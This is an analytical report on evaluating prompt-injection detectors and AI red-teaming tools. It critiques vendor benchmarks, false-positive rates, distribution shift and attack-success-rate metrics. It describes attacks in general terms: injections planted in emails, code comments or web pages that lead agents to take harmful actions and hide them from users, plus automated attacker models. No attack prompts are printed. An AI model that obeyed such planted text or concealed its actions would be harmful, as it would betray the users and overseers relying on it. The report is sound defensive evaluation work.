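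Whether low precision matters depends on what happens after a flag. Five thousand false alarms do little harm if they only add lines to a log, but they do a lot if each one blocks a customer. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to defences against deception. In its example, a bank might accept many unnecessary phone calls to confirm large transfers, but it wouldn't want to block routine transfers. The paper also suggests checking only high-value decisions, since attacks should make up a larger share of those.

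### Many checks in one task

Even a false positive rate of 0.5% adds up over a long document, as it did for the 40-segment contracts. If a guardrail wrongly flags 0.5% of benign chunks and its errors are independent, it flags about 22% of benign 50-chunk documents (1 − 0.995⁵⁰). Lowering the rate for whole documents to 0.5% would require a rate of about 0.01% per chunk. The best detector in *PromptShield* missed more than half of attacks even at a false positive rate of 0.05%.

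Check Point doesn't specify whether its figure applies to a chunk, a request or a whole document. A buyer should ask, because the answer could determine whether the product can read contracts at all.

Agents have the same problem with tool results. Liu took 97 AgentDojo tasks and replayed the correct tool calls for each, without a language model or any attacks. This produced 339 clean tool results, about 3.5 per task. Liu counted a task as blocked if the detector flagged any of its results, since the user would lose the task or have to wait for a person to approve it.

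| Detector | Clean tool results flagged | Tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Protect AI, version 1 | 3.5% | 12.4% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 30.1% | 69.1% |
| Prompt Guard, version 1 | 31.9% | 53.6% |

Both Protect AI detectors blocked about as many tasks as they would if their errors were independent. The first Prompt Guard flagged slightly more results than Protect AI's second version but blocked far fewer tasks, because its false alarms occurred more often within the same tasks. Since the independence assumption can be much less accurate for one product than for another, a buyer has to count blocked tasks directly.

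Detectors can flag ordinary text. In one banking task, the user wanted to change a password and pay a bill. PIGuard flagged the tool's confirmation that the password had been updated, giving it the maximum score, so an agent that relied on PIGuard would have failed the task.

### A leaderboard ranked by F1

GuardionAI publishes a *Prompt Security Leaderboard* that ranks products by F1. Its own guardrail, ModernGuard, comes first with 86.3%, and Azure Prompt Shield is second with 43.0%. ModernGuard has a recall of 84.6% and a false positive rate of 16.3%, compared with 27.9% and 2.4% for Azure Prompt Shield.

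The published rates imply that somewhat more than half of the test items were attacks. The table below applies the same recall and false positive rates to 100,000 requests, of which 1,000 (1%) are attacks.

| Product | F1 on GuardionAI's test | Attacks flagged | Benign requests flagged | Precision at 1% | F1 at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernGuard | 86.3% | 846 | 16,137 | 5.0% | 9.4% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 43.0% | 279 | 2,376 | 10.5% | 15.3% |
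| Google Model Armor | 18.7% | 107 | 4,653 | 2.2% | 3.7% |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 10.8% | 57 | 297 | 16.1% | 8.4% |

At a base rate of 1%, Azure now has about twice ModernGuard's precision and a higher F1. GuardionAI's test had too few benign items for ModernGuard's false alarms to lower its precision much. With 99 benign requests for each attack, the same false positive rate produces about 19 false alarms for each attack ModernGuard catches.

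Ranking by precision would be no better. Bedrock would then come first, although it missed 943 of the 1,000 attacks. Of these four products, only Model Armor is clearly worse than another, since Azure caught more attacks with fewer false alarms. The choice between ModernGuard and Azure depends on how much harm a missed attack would do compared with a false alarm. ModernGuard caught 567 more attacks but raised 13,761 more false alarms, or about 24 for each extra attack caught. That might be acceptable for an agent that can move money, if a flag only sends the payment to a person for approval, but it would be hard to justify for a shop's chat assistant.

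GuardionAI also made the test, selecting the attacks and setting the products to what it describes as "medium to medium-high" sensitivity. The leaderboard gives results at only one sensitivity setting for each product, so it doesn't show whether ModernGuard would still catch more attacks than Azure if both had a false positive rate of 2.4%.

### One threshold for every test

In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) describe a method for making such comparisons fairer. They work for Constellation Network, which sells Gate AI, so this is another vendor testing its own product. Their test used 12,111 prompts from 16 public collections.

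Vendors often choose a separate threshold for each collection, which makes every score look better. Constellation Network's *Gate AI on the Public Prompt-Injection Leaderboard* (2026) points out that this assumes advance knowledge of which test the detector will be run on. Goehausen and Sousa used a single threshold for all 16 collections, chosen to give the highest F1 while keeping the false positive rate across the whole set to 1%. They think users start to ignore or bypass a detector at roughly that rate.

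At that threshold, Gate AI had a recall of 95.4%, a false positive rate of 1.0% and an F1 of 97.4%. Without the limit, the threshold with the highest F1 had a recall of 98.9%, a false positive rate of 4.2% and an F1 of 98.7%. If 1% of requests were attacks, though, precision would be about 49% at the first threshold and 19% at the second.

A high F1 score is easy to get here because about 73% of the prompts were attacks. A program that flagged every prompt would have scored 84.4%.

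The second part of the method is to match two products' operating points before comparing them. If a published test gives a competitor's false positive rate on a collection, Goehausen and Sousa adjust Gate AI's threshold until it has the same rate there. On a collection called ILION-Bench, Gate AI had an F1 of 74.6% at its usual threshold, while an earlier test had given Lakera Guard 80.9%. But Lakera Guard had reached that score with a false positive rate of 29.5%. When Goehausen and Sousa matched that rate, Gate AI's F1 rose to 83.9%, higher than Lakera Guard's.

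This is a better comparison than the leaderboard's, but it has weaknesses that favour Gate AI. Goehausen and Sousa picked each matched threshold using the same prompts they then scored it on, which they acknowledge slightly inflates the result. They took Lakera Guard's scores from other people's papers, some from 2024, rather than running it themselves. For three collections they found no false positive rate for Lakera Guard, so they set Gate AI's to 1% and compared the scores anyway. Because every prompt fitted into one chunk, the 1% limit doesn't show how often Gate AI would flag a long benign document.

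### Harmless text that looks like an attack

A programmer might ask a coding assistant whether they can ignore a warning in their code. The word "ignore" is common in prompt injections, and some detectors learn to treat it as evidence of an attack. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduced a test called NotInject to measure this kind of over-blocking.

The researchers first compared word frequencies in attacks and ordinary prompts to find trigger words, which were much more common in attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise removed words that didn't belong on the list. GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless sentences using the remaining words, and the researchers checked the sentences by hand. This produced 339 harmless prompts, with equal numbers containing one, two and three trigger words.

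All the prompts in NotInject are benign, so every flag is a false alarm. In 2024 the first Prompt Guard flagged 99% of them, the second version of Protect AI's detector 43% and Lakera Guard 12%. Li and Liu describe Protect AI's result as close to random guessing, but a detector that never flagged anything would get a perfect score on this test. Llama Guard 3 flagged one prompt, but it caught only 28% of the attacks in their other tests. A NotInject score therefore has to be read alongside the detector's recall, the share of attacks it catches.

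Newer detectors do much better. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), LLaDA-Guard flagged none of the prompts. Qwen3Guard flagged none of those with one trigger word and 3.5% of those with three, while IBM's Granite flagged 1.8% and 10.6%, respectively.

At this level, the scores depend on a handful of prompts. Constellation Network gives Gate AI's false positive rate on NotInject as 2.06%, or seven of the 339 prompts, while the figure in its technical report works out at about 2.7%, or nine prompts. The test is also too small to confirm a claim such as Lakera's 0.5%. A product that flagged none of the 339 could still have a true rate of up to about 0.9% on similar prompts, at 95% confidence. Confirming a rate below 0.5% would take about 600 benign prompts with no false alarms.

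NotInject may also be easier than real traffic. Li and Liu warn that it could understate the problem in specialised fields such as healthcare and finance. Shire and Kim built a harder set by combining 872 benign prompts from public collections, on topics such as security and system prompts, with 600 written for the test. One of their own detectors had an F1 of 98.8% on ordinary test data and flagged 1.2% of the benign prompts there, but it flagged 31% of the 872 from public collections.

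Those 872 prompts were on topics likely to cause trouble, so 31% isn't an estimate for ordinary traffic, though it may be closer to what a company's security staff would experience. Changing the threshold didn't let any of the three detectors that Shire and Kim trained keep its F1 at 95% or more while flagging 10% or less of these prompts. One version of the best detector gave about a third of the harder benign prompts a score of 0.9 or above, so it misclassified them with high confidence.

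Shire and Kim also tried adding harmless prompts that resembled attacks to the training data. This nearly eliminated false alarms on the prompts written for the test, but many remained on prompts from public collections. A vendor could probably improve its NotInject score the same way without helping its customers much.

A guardrail's block can be worse for a user than a model's refusal. Shire and Kim note that a model that wrongly refuses may still help after the user rephrases, but a prompt that the guardrail blocks never reaches the model. The harm is less visible in an agent that stores notes for later use. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) describes a detector with an over-blocking rate of 42.8%, meaning that it would refuse about two in five harmless notes on security topics. The agent would gradually become unable to remember how its owner had configured it, and the owner might not find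 out why.

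## Do detectors work on data they were not built on?

Developers of prompt injection detectors report near-perfect accuracy on their own test sets, according to *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026). These figures can be accurate and still mislead buyers because of how developers usually build the test sets. They collect texts from several public datasets, shuffle them, train the detector on most of them and test it on the rest. The test texts are new to the detector, but they come from the same datasets as thousands of texts it was trained on.

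Suppose a detector is trained and tested on data in which every attack is a role-play jailbreak and every benign text is an office email. It could get a perfect score just by learning to recognise office email. It would then be useless to a company whose agent reads suppliers' messages, because an attack hidden in an email also looks like email. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between a detector's training data and the data it later has to judge.

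### Leaving out a whole dataset

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much the usual evaluation method overstates a detector's performance. Fomin works for Zenity, a security vendor, but the main results are about Fomin's own activation probes, not a competitor's products. Fomin trained the probes on about 105,000 texts from 18 datasets of jailbreaks, injections, harmful requests and ordinary prompts.

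Fomin first shuffled all the texts, then repeatedly trained a probe on four fifths of them and tested it on the remaining fifth. With Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's AUC was 0.996. Fomin then trained on every dataset except one, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The AUC fell to 0.912 in this leave-one-dataset-out test. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

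The loss varied too much between datasets for a buyer to correct for it by taking eight points off a vendor's score. On the Enron archive of real office email, the Llama probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of emails when the training data included others from the archive, and 17.4% when it didn't. On InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool results, the Llama probe detected 98.9% of attacks without having trained on the set, while a probe on the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B detected none.

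Eleven of the datasets contained only attacks or only benign texts, so a probe could label their texts correctly just by recognising the dataset. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify which dataset a text came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the raw activations that the main probes read, and 96.6% of the time using a processed form of them.

The probes could have used a shortcut, but this doesn't show that they did. When Fomin removed the 14 features that looked most like shortcuts, the AUC changed by only 0.1 points because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap. The gap in accuracy was 12.5 points on five datasets that mixed attacks with benign texts, so single-label datasets can't fully explain it.

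Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight and training the detector to hide which dataset a text came from. Their effects on accuracy for datasets left out of training ranged from −1.75 to +0.7 points. Deleting the 16 signals that best identified the dataset gave the worst result, while deleting 16 random signals made almost no difference. The information that identifies a dataset seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack, which would make it hard to remove one and keep the other.

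An early version of the detector in *GuardNet* (2026) did well on the datasets it was trained on, but its F1 was only 46% on a dataset its developers had held out.

A language model acting as a judge doesn't need to be trained on attack datasets, but its results depend on how developers word its instructions. Fomin gave Llama-3.1-8B four sets of instructions, and the share of indirect injections it detected ranged from 11% to 93%. The set that detected 93% also flagged 91% of the benign emails in one dataset.

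### Familiar attacks in unfamiliar text

Detectors that companies can download show the same weakness as Fomin's research probes. Liu, whose count of blocked tasks appeared above, ran 15 of them on AgentDojo, on BIPIA, which plants instructions in emails, tables and answers to coding questions, and on τ-bench, which simulates customer-service agents for a shop and an airline. The table gives the share of injections that five of the detectors caught at a false positive rate of 1%.

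| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |

A detector's rank on BIPIA did not predict its rank on AgentDojo. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.01, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Even between the two agent tests, the correlation was only 0.28.

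PIGuard's training data explains its BIPIA score. Liu found 1,116 BIPIA inputs in that data, with complete emails, tables and code answers. None contained the attacks in Liu's test, but the BIPIA project had produced both the training and test attacks and inserted them into the same kinds of document.

PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts instead of parts of tool results. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool results that carried one of those 53 attacks and 55.8% of those that carried one of the other nine, so training on the words of an attack didn't help when the text around them was unfamiliar.

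Horizon-Labs, which was trained on injections planted in documents and tool results, did best on both agent tests. In the training sources checked, Liu found no attacks copied from any of the three tests. Buyers should therefore ask what kind of text a vendor trained its detector on, as well as how many attacks the training data included.

Liu's audit undermines an earlier recommendation of PIGuard. Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* gave PIGuard an F1 of 86% on BIPIA's emails and 91% on its tables, and concluded that it was effective against indirect injection. But PIGuard had been trained on BIPIA. The test also took its benign texts from a different dataset, WildGuardMix. All the attacks were inside emails or tables and all the benign texts were prompts, so a detector could separate them by format alone. Another detector, Sentinel, had an F1 of 87% on the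 emails and 3% on the tables. Mozilla.ai makes a tool for running open guardrails, so it has an interest in people using them, though not obviously in PIGuard doing best.

Changing the threshold may not help with unfamiliar attacks. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set two versions of Prompt Guard 2 and a Protect AI detector to flag 1% of the benign prompts in one dataset, then tested them on other kinds of attack at the same thresholds. The share missed ranged from 1% to 97%. On a scale from 0 (certainly harmless) to 1 (certainly an attack), the missed attacks scored about 0.01 or less on average. A threshold low enough to catch them would also flag a lot of ordinary text.

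### Newly written attacks

Writing new attacks is another way to test whether a detector depends on familiar data. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025), of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, tested ten open guardrail models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Young reports that the models detected 54–91% of the public prompts and 3–50% of the new ones, though the paper's results for individual models give slightly different ranges.

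| Model | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts | Recall on all harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 82.0% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 78.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 77.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 44.9% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 44.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 57.6% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32.2% |
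| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21.8% |

The accuracy figures in the first two columns can't be compared fairly because about 500 of the public prompts were benign, but only ten of the new ones were. Accuracy includes benign prompts that the model correctly allowed. Llama Guard 3 8B allowed nearly everything, so its accuracy fell 26 points when most of the benign prompts were gone. It caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets.

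Qwen3Guard did catch a much smaller share of the new attacks: Young's totals imply about a third, compared with about 90% of the public ones. It may have been trained on the public prompts or on others like them. But the new attacks were probably also harder, because many disguised a harmful request as business or research. Young acknowledges that the study can't separate these explanations, and that people who write attacks for a test may favour styles they expect to succeed. With only 145 new prompts, each result on them has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

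Young recommends judging guardrails mainly by how well they generalise. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B ranks first on that measure because its accuracy fell by only 6.5 points, but it was right about half the time on both sets. A small drop can mean that a detector works badly everywhere, so a buyer should look at recall on new attacks and the false positive rate.

### Companies testing other companies' products

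*How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* covers the guardrails built into three cloud platforms, each at its strictest settings and with the same language model behind it. The study comes from Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products and could benefit if those guardrails looked weak.

| Platform | Jailbreaks blocked by the input filter (of 123) | Benign prompts blocked by the input filter (of 1,000) |
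|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 1 |
| 2 | 112 | 6 |
| 3 | 114 | 131 |

Platform 3 caught two more jailbreaks than Platform 2 but also blocked 125 more harmless prompts, most of them maths questions. No output filter blocked more than two answers to jailbreaks, partly because the model often refused on its own.

Unit 42 didn't name the platforms, so buyers can't use the results to choose one. It finished testing before 10 March 2025. The jailbreaks came from JailbreakBench, a public collection that the platforms' developers could have trained on, so Platform 2's 91% may overstate how well it would handle new jailbreaks.

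HiveTraceLab, which makes guardrails, ran a much wider comparison. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) ran 35 open guards on 44 datasets, arranged in 19 groups. Their own model came third, but it came fifth without the three groups that were HiveTraceLab's own test sets, which the team had used during development.

The ranking uses a geometric mean, which penalises specialised products because a single group score near zero sharply lowers the overall score. Prompt Guard 2 finished near the bottom with less than 0.001 out of 1, probably because many of the groups test for harmful content, which Meta didn't build it to detect.

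Oblakov and colleagues also searched their training data for copies of the test items, a check called a contamination audit. In HiveTraceLab's data, they found at least 27.1% of its Russian prompt injection test, 21.3% of the prompts from a public test called Aegis 2.0 and 10.0% of the attacks from another called S-Eval. Outsiders can rarely do such an audit. Only two of the 15 detectors that Liu tested had enough published training data to check.

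The model caught all but four of the 4,417 Russian attacks. Removing the copied items barely changed this result, but Oblakov and colleagues still don't treat it as independent evidence, because the model had trained on part of the test. Their search for copied items also can't detect translations. It found almost no overlap with the English version of the test, although that version contains the same attacks.

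The team also held back 156 Russian conversations and ran the finished model on them once. The model caught 91% of the attacks but wrongly flagged 40 of 71 safe replies, or 56%. It had flagged 4% of safe replies on a test set the team used during development. The sample is small, but even the low end of the margin of error, 45%, is about ten times that 4%.

### Vendors that put themselves first

Alice and NeuralTrust each tested its own guardrail against competitors and ranked it first, as GuardionAI did with its leaderboard. The table shows the recall in each vendor's test, with the false positive rate in brackets.

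| Tester | Its own product | Amazon Bedrock | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardionAI | 84.6% (16.3%) | 5.7% (0.3%) | 27.9% (2.4%) |
| Alice | 82.6% (5.4%) | 46.3% (9.8%) | 27.3% (2.8%) |
| NeuralTrust | 92.0% (2.3%) | 74.1% (0.0%) | 33.0% (0.0%) |

Bedrock's recall ranges from 6% to 74% across these tests. The testers used different prompts and probably different settings and versions. Those choices evidently affected the results so much that a buyer can learn little about the product from any one of these rankings.

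A detector's score depends partly on what the test counts as an attack. NeuralTrust built its test around its own categories of attack and acknowledges that this gives its product an advantage. *Alice AI Security Benchmark Report Summary* (Johnston, 2025) describes more than 28,000 prompts, including some that try to get a model to produce hate speech or misinformation. Including these prompts puts specialised detectors such as Prompt Guard 2, which had a recall of 51%, at a disadvantage.

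The benign prompts in a test matter just as much as the attacks. In *Benchmarking LLM Guardrail Providers*, Kumar tested Pangea for TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway to several companies' guardrails. Pangea caught 99% of attacks but also flagged about a third of the 200 benign prompts, which gave it a precision of 75%. Kumar had deliberately chosen benign prompts that touched on security. Pangea would probably have flagged far fewer if they had been about something like opening hours.

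The choice of threshold can also change which product scores higher. NeuralTrust advertises an 18-point lead over Bedrock "at matched false-positive rates", but its own results show a rate of 2.3% for NeuralTrust and 0.0%, rounded, for Bedrock. On 10,800 benign prompts, that is about 250 false alarms compared with at most five. NeuralTrust's strictest published setting still has a false-positive rate of 2.1%, so nobody outside the company can tell which product would catch more attacks at Bedrock's rate.

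Alice had the highest F1 and precision, but Azure raised about half as many false alarms. An open detector from Deepset caught 95.5% of attacks but also flagged 77% of benign prompts. Johnston, who works in marketing at Alice, doesn't give the thresholds or the competitors' settings.

NeuralTrust measured its best figure, 99.8% recall on indirect injection, on a held-out part of the detector's own training data, which is the weakness Fomin describes. Recall was lower on some sources that matter to agents, at 95.2% for injections in code repositories and 81.1% for those in web pages an agent browses.

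### Other languages

The choice of test languages can also favour a vendor that trained its product on languages a competitor neglected. In Alice's test, its own product had an F1 of 78.0% in Chinese, while Bedrock had 1.1% in Chinese and 38.2% in French. But NeuralTrust found that Bedrock caught 79% of French attacks with almost no false alarms, which would give an F1 of about 88%. The two companies may not have tested the same tier or version of Bedrock, because NeuralTrust tested the "Standard" tier almost a year after Alice published its results, and Alice doesn't say which tier it used.

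Research outside these companies supports the worry that detectors work less well on data they were not built on. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) tested simple defences in ten languages on six models, and found that their effectiveness varied with both language and model. *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (2026) found that most existing detectors worked well in English but much less well in languages with little training data, such as Javanese. GPT and Claude models used as judges performed fairly consistently across languages. The paper also proposes its own detector, which ranked first in the comparison.

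Detectors don't always do worse outside English. HiveTraceLab's Russian and English injection tests contain the same attacks, so they come close to isolating the effect of language. Ten of the 15 guards compared on them caught more attacks in Russian. Qwen3Guard-8B, for example, caught 83% in English and 90% in Russian, though Llama Guard 4 dropped from 66% in English to 53% in Russian. The tests contain no benign prompts, so some of the guards that caught more in Russian may just flag more Russian text of every kind.

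### Real traffic

None of these studies measured detection on a company's live traffic. Part of the reason, according to *GuardNet*, is that labelled data from real use is scarce, has very uneven numbers of attacks and benign texts, and often comes with a licence that rules out commercial use. One stage of *GuardNet*'s testing used 50 prompts written by a language model instead. A more basic obstacle is that calculating recall requires knowing which inputs were attacks, including those the detector missed, and finding them means reading a large sample of customers' private messages.

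NeuralTrust uses a language model to help check its detectors' decisions on customers' traffic, but the detection rates it advertises come from its own test sets. Anthropic's trial on real traffic in December 2025 measured how often its system flagged an exchange but not how many attacks it missed.

Simulated tool results are a poor substitute for real ones because even their formatting affects a detector. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's tool results and left only the values, PIGuard's false positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it caught almost as many attacks as before. Real web pages and long documents differ from AgentDojo's tidy records far more than those two formats differ from each other.

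False alarms may be easier to predict than missed attacks. The detectors that flagged the most benign tool results in AgentDojo mostly also flagged the most in τ-bench, with an agreement of 0.67 between the two rankings. But a detector that rarely flagged ordinary writing could still flag many benign tool results. The second version of Protect AI's detector flagged 1.2% of business emails and 66.9% of τ-bench's benign tool results.

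## How do red-teaming products work, and what do their success rates measure?

Red-teaming products let a company attack its own system and see what happens, which is useful because the attacks its detector misses in live traffic are hard to count. Most of these products summarise the results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack goals that a judge counts as achieved under some rule about how many attempts each goal gets.

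Almost all of these products follow the same steps. Suppose a company wants to test the agent that reads its suppliers' emails. The tester sets a goal, such as getting the agent to forward a contract to an outside address. An attack generator, which may be a fixed list, a program, another language model or a person, supplies an email designed to achieve that goal. The tester places the email in a test mailbox and gives the target, a copy of the agent, its usual work. A judge then decides whether the agent forwarded the contract. Some generators use that result to write a better email and try again. The product then reports which attacks worked, often sorted by category and severity.

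The products differ mainly in where their attacks come from and how much a person has to decide.

### Open-source tools

NVIDIA's garak is a scanner. In *garak*, Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) compare it to Nmap, which finds the machines on a network by sending them messages and analysing the replies. Each garak "probe" sends the target (which garak calls the "generator") prompts designed to expose one kind of weakness, and a "detector" examines the answers. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) counted 33 categories of probe, most of them containing one to five probes. The probes cover jailbreaks, prompt injection and faults such as recommending software packages that don't exist.

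Most of garak's probes send fixed prompts in order, so a scan is largely a static test. Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that a set plan can make an audit brittle, and they include a few probes that adapt, such as one that uses a trained attacker model to converse with the target. Some detectors only search for particular words and therefore detect only the failure their developer had in mind, so garak also uses trained classifiers.

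A scan can easily miss a weakness that shows up only some of the time, because language models can answer the same prompt differently on each run. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) used garak to send each model 35 attack variants, three times each. An attack that works one time in ten would fail all three times in about 73% of such tests (0.9³).

Microsoft's *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) is a set of components for red teaming. "Converters" translate, rephrase or encode a prompt, "scorers" judge the answers, and "orchestrators" run the attack. A simple orchestrator sends a list of prompts, while a more elaborate one has an attacker model read each answer and decide what to send next. In a demonstration with GPT-4o as the attacker, PyRIT extracted the passwords for the first four of ten levels of Gandalf, an online game by Lakera in which players try to get a chatbot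 to reveal a password. PyRIT's design also lets testers check for indirect injection by delivering an attack by email or on a web page.

Users of a third tool, Promptfoo, describe their tests in a configuration file. Plug-ins generate the attacks and software grades the results, according to *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026). A team can rerun the same file after each change to its application.

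### Commercial platforms and expert teams

Dheekonda, who helped write PyRIT, and his co-authors work for the security company Dreadnode. They say that users of the open tools spend more time assembling attacks than studying the target. On Dreadnode's platform, the user describes a goal in ordinary language, and an agent chooses from more than 45 attacks, 450 prompt transformations and 130 scorers. The agent then runs the attacks, grades the severity of what it finds and matches the findings to published lists of AI risks.

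The company says this reduces weeks of work to hours. In its own case study, the platform attacked Meta's model Llama Scout and achieved an ASR of about 85% without anyone writing code. Much of that success came from a method that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and drops the least promising versions. Because the target was a model, the result gives little information about an application that has its own tools, data and guardrail.

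An expert team can use the same software but decides for itself what to look for. Microsoft's red team had used PyRIT in more than 100 operations by 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes the team's move from entirely manual probing to manual work supported by automation. One benefit of automation is that the team can repeat an attack often enough to estimate how likely it is to work.

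Automated red teaming doesn't necessarily reveal new kinds of risk. NVIDIA describes a garak scan as a "highest-priority assessment of models before release", but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the company 0% for open-ended red teaming by outsiders. This was because garak collects known kinds of weakness, while the assessment required qualified experts to look for risks that nobody had considered. An expert testing the supplier-email agent might ask what would happen if a criminal took over a real supplier's account and replied within an existing conversation, which a scanner will test only if someone has already thought of it.

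### Public competitions

In a red-teaming competition, many people attack the same systems for prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan, with AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes as partners. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models.

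In each scenario, an agent was doing an ordinary task and the participant could plant text in one place, such as an email, a code comment or a web page. Participants saw the conversation so far and knew exactly what harmful action they had to make the agent take. A program checked whether the agent took that action. In most scenarios, a language model also checked whether the agent's final answer hid the action from the user, and an attack had to pass both checks.

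Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate (ASR), at 0.5% of attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5%. Participants succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios (35%) against Opus 4.5, and in all 37 against Gemini. A vendor could therefore correctly report either 0.5% or 35% for the same test of Opus 4.5.

A success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try an attack and see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attacks tried and 12.8% of those submitted.

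Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because real attackers rarely know so much about the conversation or the agent's tools. That is reasonable for a typical attacker, but a determined one could exceed these rates, since successes against every model were still accumulating at a roughly steady pace when the contest ended.

In an earlier and larger contest, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), participants made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Those totals give a success rate of about 3.4%, but the paper reports an overall average of 12.7%, which must have been calculated differently. When the organisers reran a selected set of the attacks, the share of goals achieved approached 100% for most models within ten queries.

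### More attacks, weaker defence

Vendors may also advertise how many working attacks they have found. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether a larger collection of attacks produces a better defence. In its most striking comparison, the larger collection produced a worse defence.

They began with two published tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Both train an attacker model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever one of its injections works. The team ran each tool against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and broke 69% of the tasks, while RL-Hammer found 4,282 and broke 33%.

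The team then trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection, rewarding it for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection, and tested both copies on 40 other tasks with three kinds of attack that were absent from their training. Under whichever attack worked best, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection obeyed the attacker in 19 of the 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's collection.

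He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second model and a second training method, in which the model copies recorded examples of correct behaviour. They also built a third attack tool, PIPETTE-Red. The table gives the number of tasks, out of 40, in which the best attack succeeded after training.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
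|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying examples | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, copying examples | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith found more attacks than RL-Hammer against both models, yet its collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four rows. In the last three rows, the two tools differ by only one or two tasks, too few to rank them. The sample is small because two of the test attacks make up to about 250 attempts per task. The 40 tasks are unusually hard to defend, because the team chose ones in which simpler attacks had already worked on the unprotected Qwen3-4B, so 19 out of 40 is not an estimate of how often attacks would succeed on ordinary tasks.

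The likely cause is that an attacker model, once it finds a technique that works, can keep collecting rewards by using it on one task after another. Both tools encourage variety, but they measure it by wording. The RL-Hammer paper had already reported that its attacker could satisfy such a measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of rewordings may therefore learn to resist only a few techniques.

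To check this, He and colleagues sorted the attacks by technique and had a language model grade how well the techniques found so far could explain a set of unseen attacks. For PISmith and RL-Hammer, the grades levelled off early, although the tools kept finding more attacks. The researchers haven't compared the model's grades with human judgement, and they don't claim that repetition is the only cause.

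PIPETTE-Red gives its attacker an extra reward for a working attack that uses a new technique. It found 8,299 attacks against Qwen3-4B, the most of the three tools, and its collections gave the best defence in every row. A large collection evidently does no harm in itself, but a count of attacks doesn't measure how many different weaknesses they exploit. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that when a vendor mentions thousands of successful attacks, it's fair to ask how many of them were the same attack.

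Human testers also submit near-identical attacks. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates from their results but kept reworded ones. One participant contributed 63 successful attacks that used the same template with slight changes, and these worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

The models on which a vendor collected its attacks also matter. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on other models, the 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on those models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had worked on the much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, so a vendor could collect many attacks from weak models and learn almost nothing about a strong one.

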